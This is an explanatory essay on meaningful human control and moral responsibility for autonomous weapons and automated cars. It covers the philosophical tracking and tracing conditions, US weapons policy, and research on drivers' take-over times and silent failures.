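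Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The existing treaty has no protocol on autonomous weapons yet, so it places no special duty on the person who launches one. The general laws of war still apply to that person. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

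### The US directive

American policy is more specific about people. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires such weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban them or require a human to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this phrase about human judgment from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

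The directive does, however, give particular officials and soldiers their own duties.

| Who | What the 2023 directive requires |
|---|---|
| Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approve the weapon before formal development, after checking that its design allows for human judgment and keeps attacks within intended limits of time and place |
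| Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman | Approve it again before fielding, after checking tests, training and a legal review |
| Heads of the military departments | Certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment |
| Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon | Use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement |

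After a bad strike, investigators would know which officials had approved the weapon, so these officials are at least answerable. Whether they are also blameworthy depends on what the tests showed. But some weapons don't need senior approval, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

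Some of this may have changed, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive, partly to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), the memorandum holds commanders at every level personally accountable, but the obligations the summary lists concern censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, not attacks on the wrong people.

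Targeting procedures are changing too, which matters to anyone who relies on them as Roorda does. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a US doctrine revised in April 2026 that envisages moving from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, much as Sparrow predicted. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be true, since the doctrine describes the future. But a person who only monitors is on the loop rather than in it, and it would be fair to blame them for failing to stop a strike only if they had a real chance to notice a problem and intervene.

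## What kind of control would keep humans responsible?

A chance to notice a problem and intervene may not be enough to make blame fair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to work out what else is needed, starting with people who have some control over a machine but not enough. One person is beside the machine but can't affect the morally important part of the process, or has too little information to influence it sensibly. Another makes deliberate choices that affect the outcome but misjudges what the machine can do. For example, an officer might decide where to send an aircraft, wrongly believing that it recognises white flags.

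Matthias thought that people can't control what they can't predict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require prediction, and propose two other conditions for meaningful human control, both of which they present as necessary. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, which they call tracking. Its behaviour must also lead back to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it, which they call tracing.

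### Guidance control

Both conditions come from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, which is about ordinary human actions. The theory is compatibilist, so it allows that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes fully explain it. Libertarians about free will think responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes. A libertarian might conclude that handing a decision to a machine ends human responsibility for it, because the machine has no such power. Compatibilism doesn't force that conclusion, which is one reason Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose it. They don't defend it against its rivals, so their account depends on the assumption that responsibility in ordinary cases requires something like guidance control.

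For Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it, which they call its mechanism, is "moderately" responsive to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations the person would recognise a strong reason against the action and act differently because of it. An agoraphobic man who sees an injured stranger from his window may accept that he ought to go out and help, but his fear keeps him inside however strong the reasons are. The test is about what the process would do in other situations, and the person doesn't need the power to bring those situations about. Frankfurt's Jones can therefore pass it, because the thinking that actually moved him was responsive to reasons, even though Black would never have let him do anything else.

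The mechanism must also be the person's own. A brainwashed man may weigh reasons competently, but in a way that somebody else put into his head. Fischer and Ravizza think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This involves seeing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or resent them for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knowingly relied on a random method.

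The coin is a very simple device that decides something on a person's behalf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to complicated devices. They draw on philosophers who think the mind extends into tools and surroundings, but extending the idea doesn't really depend on that view. When a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy a radar, the process that ends in the explosion includes her planning, her staff's work and the weapon's software. We can ask whether this whole process responds to reasons and whether it is anybody's own.

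Ownership is harder to extend because ordinary deliberation belongs to one person, whereas the commander didn't write the software and the programmers didn't choose the radar. The tracing condition has to account for this division of roles.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine responsiveness to reasons with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to form the first condition. Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. In their example, a woman is watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. While she makes coffee, rain stops play and the BBC switches to last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he wins. She doesn't know that he is the champion,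 even though her belief is true and she had good evidence for it.

Nozick says that a person S knows a proposition P if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The woman fails the third condition, because she would have believed that Federer had won even if he had gone on to lose. The third and fourth conditions concern what would happen in situations that may never arise. The fourth adds to the first two because it also covers situations in which P is true but other things are a little different. A belief that meets both the third and fourth conditions changes with the facts, as a thermometer reading changes with the temperature.

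The same conditions apply to a machine if we replace "belief" with the machine's output. Suppose an army uses a system to check whether children are near a target. The system tracks this fact if it would report children whenever they were there and wouldn't when they weren't.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also retell a case about software that learnt to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. In their telling, it sorted new photos without a mistake, but it had learnt to detect snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background and the husky photos didn't. Let P be "the animal in this photo is a wolf". If P were false because the photo showed a husky in the snow, the software would still report a wolf, so it fails the third condition. If P were true but the wolf were standing on grass, the software would report a husky, so it fails the fourth. When it correctly labels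 a wolf in the snow, it is right by luck, like the woman who turned off her television.

Suppose a farmer connects this software to a trap that should catch wolves and let dogs pass. All winter it catches wolves. Then the neighbour's husky walks across the snow and the trap closes on it. The farmer meant to spare dogs, but his intention never made a difference to what the trap did in snow. So the trap was outside his control in the relevant sense, even during the months when it did what he wanted.

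A system has to respond to reasons as well as facts. Suppose the farmer replaces the software with a version that recognises wolves perfectly, and then wolves become a protected species. He now has a strong reason not to trap them. If neither he nor anybody else can make the trap stop, it tracks the facts about wolves but not the reasons for or against trapping them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both, and say a system should "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A high score on ordinary test photos wouldn't demonstrate this. The farmer would need somebody to think of testing the system with huskies in the snow.

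The requirement allows systems that work with probabilities or sometimes make mistakes, and it doesn't require anyone to predict each action. Nobody can predict which floor Matthias's lift will be on at eleven o'clock tomorrow. But with a five-minute limit on waiting times, the lift would respond to the manager's most important reason, whichever floor it was on.

### Tracing

We blame a drunk driver because his inability to control the car results from a choice he made while sober. He both made that choice and caused the accident, but with a complicated machine, someone other than the operator may have made the choice that matters.

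Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of collision avoidance systems, which make an aircraft swerve when another comes too close. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the system, but they can override it, for instance if the other pilot has clearly overridden theirs. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check before a flight whether the cockpit will let her do what she ought to do, or have someone else check for her. If she could have done this but didn't, and later can't avoid a collision, she is responsible because of the missed check. No pilot can inspect everything, so she relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did the job badly and she had no way of knowing, that person may be responsible. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks needlessly difficult.

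The tracing condition generalises from this. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy a system, there must be at least one who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately praise or blame them for the system's effects, given the part they play in it.

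The same person has to meet both clauses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon that fails this requirement because its programmers meet only the first clause and its commanders meet only the second. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) describe the same split between a carmaker and a driver.

| | Understands the system's limits? | Sees themselves as responsible for what it does? |
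|---|---|---|
| Weapon's programmers | Yes | No, they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions |
| Commander | No, because of too little training or experience | Yes |
| Carmaker | Yes | No, it had drivers accept the responsibility in its terms and conditions |
| Driver | No, they overrate the car or their own ability to take over | Yes |

Together, the programmers and the commander have all the understanding that tracing requires, but neither has enough alone. The programmers could foresee the harm but think it is someone else's job to prevent it, while the commander accepts that job but can't foresee the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this is arguably a responsibility gap.

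Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on what "in a position to understand" means. If the army offered a training course and the commander skipped it, she was in a position to understand the weapon. If the programmers knew that it misidentified people and never asked whether the commanders knew, they were in a position to see that others might blame them. On that reading, the commander and the programmers are both to blame for their ignorance, and there is no gap. A gap remains only if the commander had no way to learn about the weapon's limits and the programmers had good reason to think someone had explained them to her.

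That may not be rare, because it is hard to learn enough about an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of things a general would have to consider before using one. The list includes whether the weapon can follow the laws of war in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. An army can order the general to take responsibility for all this, but the order doesn't give her the knowledge. She may also feel less responsible than she is, since several researchers have argued that people who depend on computers for decisions come to feel less responsible for the results.

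For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody in place beforehand who is able and motivated to prevent the harm. They see finding a culprit afterwards as a secondary purpose of tracing.

### What the two conditions imply

A person in the loop doesn't guarantee human control. An operator might approve strikes by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If the target were a school bus, the light would look the same and the operator would still press the button. Their approval doesn't make the system any more responsive to moral reasons, because the strike would go ahead whatever those reasons were.

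People can also control an action through a decision made long before it. Someone who sets a thermostat before leaving for work controls the temperature of the house all day. In the dispute between Roorda and Asaro about autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore agree with Roorda that planners can control an attack that happens much later. But they doubt that today's targeting procedures are enough, since commanders may not understand the weapons well enough to meet the tracing condition. They also thought, in 2018, that robots couldn't tell civilians from people taking part in the fighting on a typical battlefield, so a weapon that started attacks there without supervision would fail to track the relevant reasons. They allow that later weapons might succeed, if armies used them only for suitable operations.

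Meaningful human control does not by itself stop a system from doing something terrible. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the weapon passes both tests for meaningful human control. It responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and its behaviour can be traced to someone who understands what she is doing. She has committed a deliberate crime, so there is no responsibility gap.

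### Turning the conditions into designs

Tracking requires a system to respond to relevant reasons, but engineers need a list of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car should always follow the traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten customs of the road, but not an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them. Engineers don't have to build all of this into the car. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can keep the two apart by giving automated cars their own lanes. Tracing requires different work, such as training and licensing drivers and studying whether they can do what the design requires of them.

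Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons by how closely each influences the action. They start from an older model by John Michon, which divides driving into strategic planning (such as choosing a destination), tactical manoeuvres (such as overtaking) and operational work (steering and braking). They take the model to imply that a car is under someone's control as long as it responds to that person at any of these levels. They think this makes control too easy, because someone who had only typed in an address would count as being in control. The model also treats software as a controller in the same sense as a human, although only the human can be responsible.

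In their version, the same turn of the wheel can have several reasons behind it. The intention to steer right is "proximal", or close to the action. The plan to get home is more distant, and traffic law and a society's values are more distant still. The driver usually has the close reasons, while designers, lawmakers and the wider society have many of the distant ones. Closeness doesn't depend on clock time, so somebody on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a proximal intention, even though the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

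Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, drove into a lorry crossing the road. The company argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities and that the driver had failed to monitor it, despite repeated warnings. They agree that the car responded to the driver's closest intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car couldn't respond to that because it didn't detect the lorry. It also didn't detect that he wasn't going to intervene, so it didn't slow down and stop at the side of the road.

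From this they conclude that more automation can mean more human control. A car that had detected the lorry would have acted more autonomously than the Tesla did and served the driver's reasons better. This is plausible as a claim about tracking. But a car that always took its owner home safely would leave him with as little to do as a passenger in a taxi, and we don't blame taxi passengers for crashes. A machine can serve a person's reasons well without making that person responsible for its mistakes.

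Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also offer two simple rules that a car might follow:

1. Respond to a closer reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the closest.

They imagine Lucy, who distrusts automation and drives herself home in thick fog. Her car lets her steer until she is about to hit a wreck she can't see, and then swerves, because her steering conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John comes to the same wreck with his car driving itself. He knows he should stop to help but is tired, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls emergency services and tells him to get out and help, because his duty to rescue people is a more distant reason than his plan to go home.

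They aren't recommending cars that force people to help strangers, and they say other rules could give drivers more freedom. But the outcome depends on how the reasons are ranked. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver can avoid her only by crossing a solid white line. The first rule would prevent the swerve unless somebody had already ranked protecting life above obeying road markings. Distance from the action can't settle which reason should take priority, so people have to decide that, and whoever builds the decision into the car becomes answerable for it. If a lorry hit John's car at the roadside, for example, he could fairly say he had tried to drive on.

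Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count the people, roads and rules around a machine as part of the "system". This is their reply to the common objection that no machine understands reasons well enough to recognise or weigh them. A separate lane for cyclists, for example, helps the system respond to a reason for protecting them, even though the lane understands nothing. They also treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet by degrees, whereas the original theory treated them as conditions that a system either meets or doesn't. This lets engineers compare designs, but it makes it harder to say when a person has enough control to deserve blame.

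Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on. One of their examples is hiring software that scores applicants' video interviews on facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its makers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and on their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark and hopes to increase diversity. Neither the employer nor the applicant gets an explanation of the scores.

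The first property is an explicit statement of where and how the system ought to work. Carmakers already define the conditions an automated car can handle, such as certain roads or weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want this definition to include moral limits too, because people can use a hammer as a weapon but ought not to. For the hiring software, the statement would include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. Writing this down may expose a problem like the one with the snow. If managers have tended to give good reviews to one kind of person, software trained on those reviews may favour applicants who resemble them, which is the opposite of what the employer wants.

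The second property is that the people and the machine have compatible representations of each other and of the task. A crash becomes likely if the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge. In hiring, an applicant, an employer and a program may each use a different definition of "teamwork".

The third concerns power. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule that people should have no more responsibility than they have authority over the system, and no more authority than they are able to use. They don't want the human to be a scapegoat when the machine goes beyond its proper limits.

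The fourth property is a visible link between what the system does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should later be able to find the decisions behind any result. This requires records of choices about design, use and policy. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property is stricter than the original tracing condition. They hold that tracing fails if nobody can readily identify the link, even when everyone decided responsibly.

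Some researchers still find all this too abstract. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, quotes a complaint that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the situations where people must apply them. His framework maps the people around a machine, from the user and any remote supervisor to designers, trainers, regulators and society. It covers what each of them can do, what they know, and how they could learn more. It also requires backups in case one form of control fails. He and his colleagues had earlier proposed a way to score how much meaningful control each person has over an automated car. Calvert finds tracking harder to capture than tracing, because somebody has to define and check the relevant reasons separately for every system. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that meaningful human control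 still has no universally accepted definition.

### Whose reasons, and how responsive?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system responds to be human and relevant. A system can fail to respond to its operator's reasons in some situations and still be under control, provided that it responds to the relevant reasons of designers, lawmakers or others. But nearly every system serves somebody's reasons. The hiring software serves the employer's wish to save money, even if it treats applicants unfairly. It passes if that is the only reason we count, but it may fail if we also count the applicants' interest in fair treatment. So two people could agree about everything the software does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

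Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control depends partly on norms and that calling a reason relevant is a moral judgement. Ordinary responsibility depends on norms too, since we can't say whether a driver was careless without some standard of care. The reply is fair, but it means that an engineer can't certify control in the way she might certify a car's braking distance. It also means that a company that chooses the relevant reasons after an accident can choose the ones its product happened to serve. With a written statement of the kind Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, the company would at least have to choose beforehand.

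The theory also doesn't set an exact level of responsiveness. Fischer and Ravizza ask for responsiveness across a "sufficiently broad range" of situations, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a reasonable threshold that depends on the purpose. For example, a robot in a care home should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. Neither pair gives a number, and a single number probably couldn't fit both robots.

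This matters most when a system passes the threshold and then harms someone. Suppose a car recognises pedestrians in nearly all cases, regulators have approved its error rate after a careful public debate, and the car kills a man it failed to recognise. The car was under meaningful human control by any standard that tolerates some errors. The regulators and the carmaker are answerable for accepting the error rate, but if the rate was reasonable, it is hard to see what any of them did wrong. Whether the death leaves a responsibility gap or is just bad luck depends on whether it is fitting to blame anyone for it.

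### Two kinds of reason

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, which on a common view is a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, a woman takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

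A driver might accelerate because he believes the road is clear when there is a child in front of the car. A car that tracked his motivating reasons would speed up and could kill the child, while one that tracked the normative reasons would brake. Veluwenkamp points out that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons as intentions and plans, which makes them motivating reasons.

He argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the theory gets much of its appeal from accounts like Fischer and Ravizza's, which explain why someone with an irresistible addiction isn't in control. The addict has plenty of motivating reasons, since he wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy him. But he can't respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. If motivating reasons were enough for control, he would be in control.

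But normative reasons create a new problem, because people can share them. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral. If a child is in the road, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have the same reason for the car to stop. If the car responds to that reason, we can't tell whose reason it responded to, so its response doesn't show who is responsible. Yet defenders of the theory do use tracking to assign responsibility. Veluwenkamp quotes Calvert and colleagues saying that drivers are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle fully responds to their intentions.

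Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses to this problem. Defenders of the theory could deny that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, but the theory would then conflict with utilitarianism and similar views, which many people hold. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would then lose the support of the theories about addicts and hypnotised people. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to decide who is responsible and leave that entirely to tracing.

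The case of the commander who deliberately uses an unlawful weapon is a good reason to agree with him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that her weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to her wrong reasons. That makes sense if tracking means responding to motivating reasons, but the weapon clearly fails if tracking means responding to normative reasons, since it doesn't respond to the facts that count most strongly against the attack. She is equally guilty either way. She understood what the weapon would do and knew that others would rightly blame her, so tracing alone explains her guilt.

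If Veluwenkamp is right, we can use tracking to judge whether a machine behaves as it should, and tracing to judge who is responsible when it doesn't. We have good reasons to want both, but a design could achieve one without the other.

Veluwenkamp also distinguishes between whether the right person is responsible for a harm and whether we can find out who that person is. The demand for visible links in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' fourth property is mostly about the second. If a firm loses the file that shows who approved a faulty product, the manager who approved it is still to blame, but we can't prove it. Missing records don't remove anyone's responsibility, but they are a serious practical problem, and Veluwenkamp thinks an account of control should solve it as well.

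### Does understanding make blame fair?

The two clauses of tracing may not be enough to decide who is responsible. Suppose an engineer tests a delivery robot and finds that it doesn't detect small children at dusk. She reports this, but the managers don't read the report carefully and launch the robot anyway. It injures a child. The engineer seems to meet both clauses, because she understood the robot's limits and knows that the neighbours may be angry with the people who built it, including her. She may be the only person who understood the danger. But it would be unfair to blame her, because she did what her job allowed and had no power to stop the launch.

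A defender could reply that the second clause is about legitimate blame, and that anger at this engineer isn't legitimate. That gives the right answer, but only because we have already judged that blaming her would be unfair, which is the judgement the clause was supposed to help us make. A better reply is that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer tracing as a necessary condition and never claim that everyone who meets it is to blame. They also say that people along the chain must be capable of carrying out their tasks. The engineer's task was to report the defect, and the managers' task was to act on it. The managers were able to understand the report, so the responsibility leads back to them.

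Under Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property, people can be held responsible only if they have both the authority and the ability to control what happens. The engineer can't be responsible for the launch because she had no authority over it. The managers can be, because they had the authority to delay it and the ability to read a report. A hiring manager may have the final say but sign whatever the software recommends. If she has no information of her own about the applicants, she has authority without ability, and the firm has set her up to take the blame.

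Taken literally, though, the rule excuses too many people. The drunk driver had very little ability to control his car, but that didn't reduce his responsibility for the crash. Similarly, a hiring manager who could have watched the interviews but chose to sign the list without doing so is more responsible than one who never had access to them. Responsibility has to depend on the ability a person had or could reasonably have kept, not just on what was left at the last moment.

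Ability requires time and practice as well as knowledge. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that a car that waits until the last second to warn its driver limits what the driver can do, and that drivers may lose their awareness of the road and their skills if the car does most of the driving. A driver can therefore understand the system when she buys the car, accept that she is responsible for it, and still be unable to take over when the car needs her to. How often that happens depends on how well people pay attention and react while a machine is driving, which researchers can measure.

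## Can a person know when to take over from a machine?

An automated car may sound an alarm when it needs its driver to take over, or it may fail without warning, leaving the driver to notice the problem. Most experiments have studied alarms, which people usually respond to within a few seconds. Failures without an alarm are harder for drivers to handle.

### Responding to an alarm

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to brake, steer or press a button to take control after an alarm, or after a dangerous event if there is no alarm. The studies had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

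Much of this range comes from differences between the tasks. In one experiment, people had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took almost 20 seconds.

To find out what makes drivers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues also compared different conditions within the same experiments.

| Condition | Effect on average take-over time |
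|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film on a fixed screen | 0.29 seconds slower |
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Alarm with sound or vibration, compared with a visual alarm alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
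| Any alarm, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

The results for closed eyes, sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Holding a phone slows people down partly because they have to put it down and move their arms, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the alarm.

When drivers have more time, they use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow response doesn't always mean that they are struggling. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, but 3.95 seconds when there was no danger of a collision or when drivers had at least 15 seconds to avoid one. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by being more careful.

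### Why the average is misleading

A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres every second. It travels 83 metres during a three-second take-over and 194 metres during a seven-second one. If the driver then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, she needs about another 55 metres to stop.

Suppose the alarm sounds seven seconds before the car would hit a broken-down lorry, when the lorry is 194 metres away. A driver with the average take-over time of 2.7 seconds stops with more than 60 metres to spare. One who takes five seconds stops just in time, and one who takes six seconds hits the lorry at about 70 km/h.

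If 99 drivers take 2.7 seconds and one takes eight, the average is still only about 2.75 seconds, but the slow driver crashes. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and report that take-over times are typically lopsided in this way, with some drivers needing much longer than average. In one study, drivers had ten seconds' warning at 100 km/h. Half responded within 3.5 seconds, but the slowest took 6.7. She might have responded faster to a shorter warning, but if not, a seven-second warning would have left her only 0.3 seconds to spare.

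The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results can't be used to determine a safe warning time.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues discuss 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers, with each manufacturer's average between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These were trained test drivers who expected trouble, so their times are only weak evidence that typical drivers respond faster on real roads.

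Speed is only part of a good take-over. Some of the drivers who took over fastest in the simulators braked or swerved dangerously. A driver can also have her hands on the wheel long before she knows what is happening around her. In a study on public roads, *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, drivers took 15 to 30 seconds after an alarm to look at the road ahead as much as they did in ordinary driving. A message on the dashboard may make this worse by drawing their eyes away from the road.

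### Noticing a failure without an alarm

A car can give a warning only if its software detects that something is wrong. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes what researchers call silent failures, in which the software malfunctions or fails to recognise an object and the car carries on without alerting anyone. At Level 2, the driver's job is to catch these failures.

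Knowing when to take over from a machine is difficult partly because people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial in equal steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes how drivers who only monitor a car have too little to do, so they become less vigilant and react more slowly.

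Drivers also need situation awareness, which is psychologists' term for perceiving what is around them, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A driver might see brake lights, realise that the traffic has stopped and foresee that her car will reach it in five seconds. If she has been reading a message, she has to work all this out after looking up. She can also lose situation awareness while looking straight ahead, if she is thinking about something else.

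Another problem is mode confusion, which is a mistake about what the automation is doing. In 1992 an Airbus A320 descended much too steeply and hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One explanation the investigators thought likely was that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which their setting meant 3,300 feet a minute.

Similar mistakes are possible in cars. In one of the steering systems that George and colleagues tested, a small force on the wheel gave the driver full control. If she then pushed less hard for more than a second, the automation gradually resumed steering. A driver could therefore hand back control without meaning to, by relaxing her grip.

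The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people to deal with whatever the machine can't. Operators are supposed to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong, yet they get little practice at doing the job themselves, and as the machine gets better they have even less practice and less reason to pay attention. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

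Better automation can still make driving safer overall, even if it makes drivers worse at catching failures. Suppose one car has a silent failure every 100 miles, and its driver, who is used to them, misses 1% of them. A better car fails every 100,000 miles, but its driver has stopped expecting failures and misses 20%. The first car has an accident every 10,000 miles on average and the second every 500,000, so the second is 50 times safer.

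### How often do people miss silent failures?

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a simulated Level 2 car. Six times during the drive, the car failed to respond to a hazard and gave no alarm. In one case a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, and in another the car drove towards roadworks. Drivers had about ten seconds between the first sign of a hazard and the collision.

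The published results cover 218 of these events, and the driver didn't take over in 32 of them, or about 15%. Drivers did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first. Even in successful take-overs, the average lead time before a collision was only about 1.1 seconds.

These drivers were unusually well prepared. They were all familiar with driver-assistance systems, had practised with a silent failure before the experiment, and then faced another every few minutes. Drivers who go months without a failure might miss more of them. But a simulated crash hurts nobody, so drivers on a real road might watch more carefully.

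Drivers supervising an automated car can fail to intervene before a crash. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) describes two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The cars hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people, and neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded that the drivers had relied too much on the system.

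The San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation system. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the car alerted the driver twice to pay attention in the 30 seconds before the crash. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, had used cannabis and was distracted by her phone. She was driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found no equipment failures or quality defects in BlueCruise.

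In September 2026 the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, over five crashes that killed three people. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that all five were into stopped vehicles. The regulator hasn't yet said what caused the crashes, so they aren't evidence that the drivers relied on the software too much.

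Fatal crashes also don't show how often people miss a failure. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that, according to Ford, drivers have covered a billion miles hands-free with BlueCruise. To work out how reliably they supervise it, we would also need to know how many times they successfully stepped in when they had to.

### What would help?

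**Driver monitoring** uses cameras or other sensors to check whether drivers are paying attention, and warns those who aren't. It can catch some obvious problems, such as looking at a phone, but the NTSB found that in both BlueCruise crashes the monitoring had failed to detect drivers looking away from the road. Poor light or an object in the way can also interfere with cameras. Even a perfect camera couldn't detect whether someone looking at the road was thinking about it. Wearable sensors, such as heart-rate trackers, might measure a driver's mental state, but Liang and colleagues describe them as still emerging and prone to errors from movement.

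The San Antonio crash also shows that detecting a driver's distraction and warning her may not be enough. If she ignores the warnings, the car needs a safe way to respond, such as slowing down.

Longer warnings give slow drivers more time. The studies that Liang and colleagues list recommend between five and 15 seconds, depending on the situation. To give a 15-second warning at 100 km/h, the car has to recognise the problem more than 400 metres away. Drivers may also treat very early warnings as false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a safety margin. If the prediction is good, this would help people who are slow for predictable reasons, such as heavy traffic or a demanding task. It would not help when the system fails silently, because the driver then gets no warning at all.

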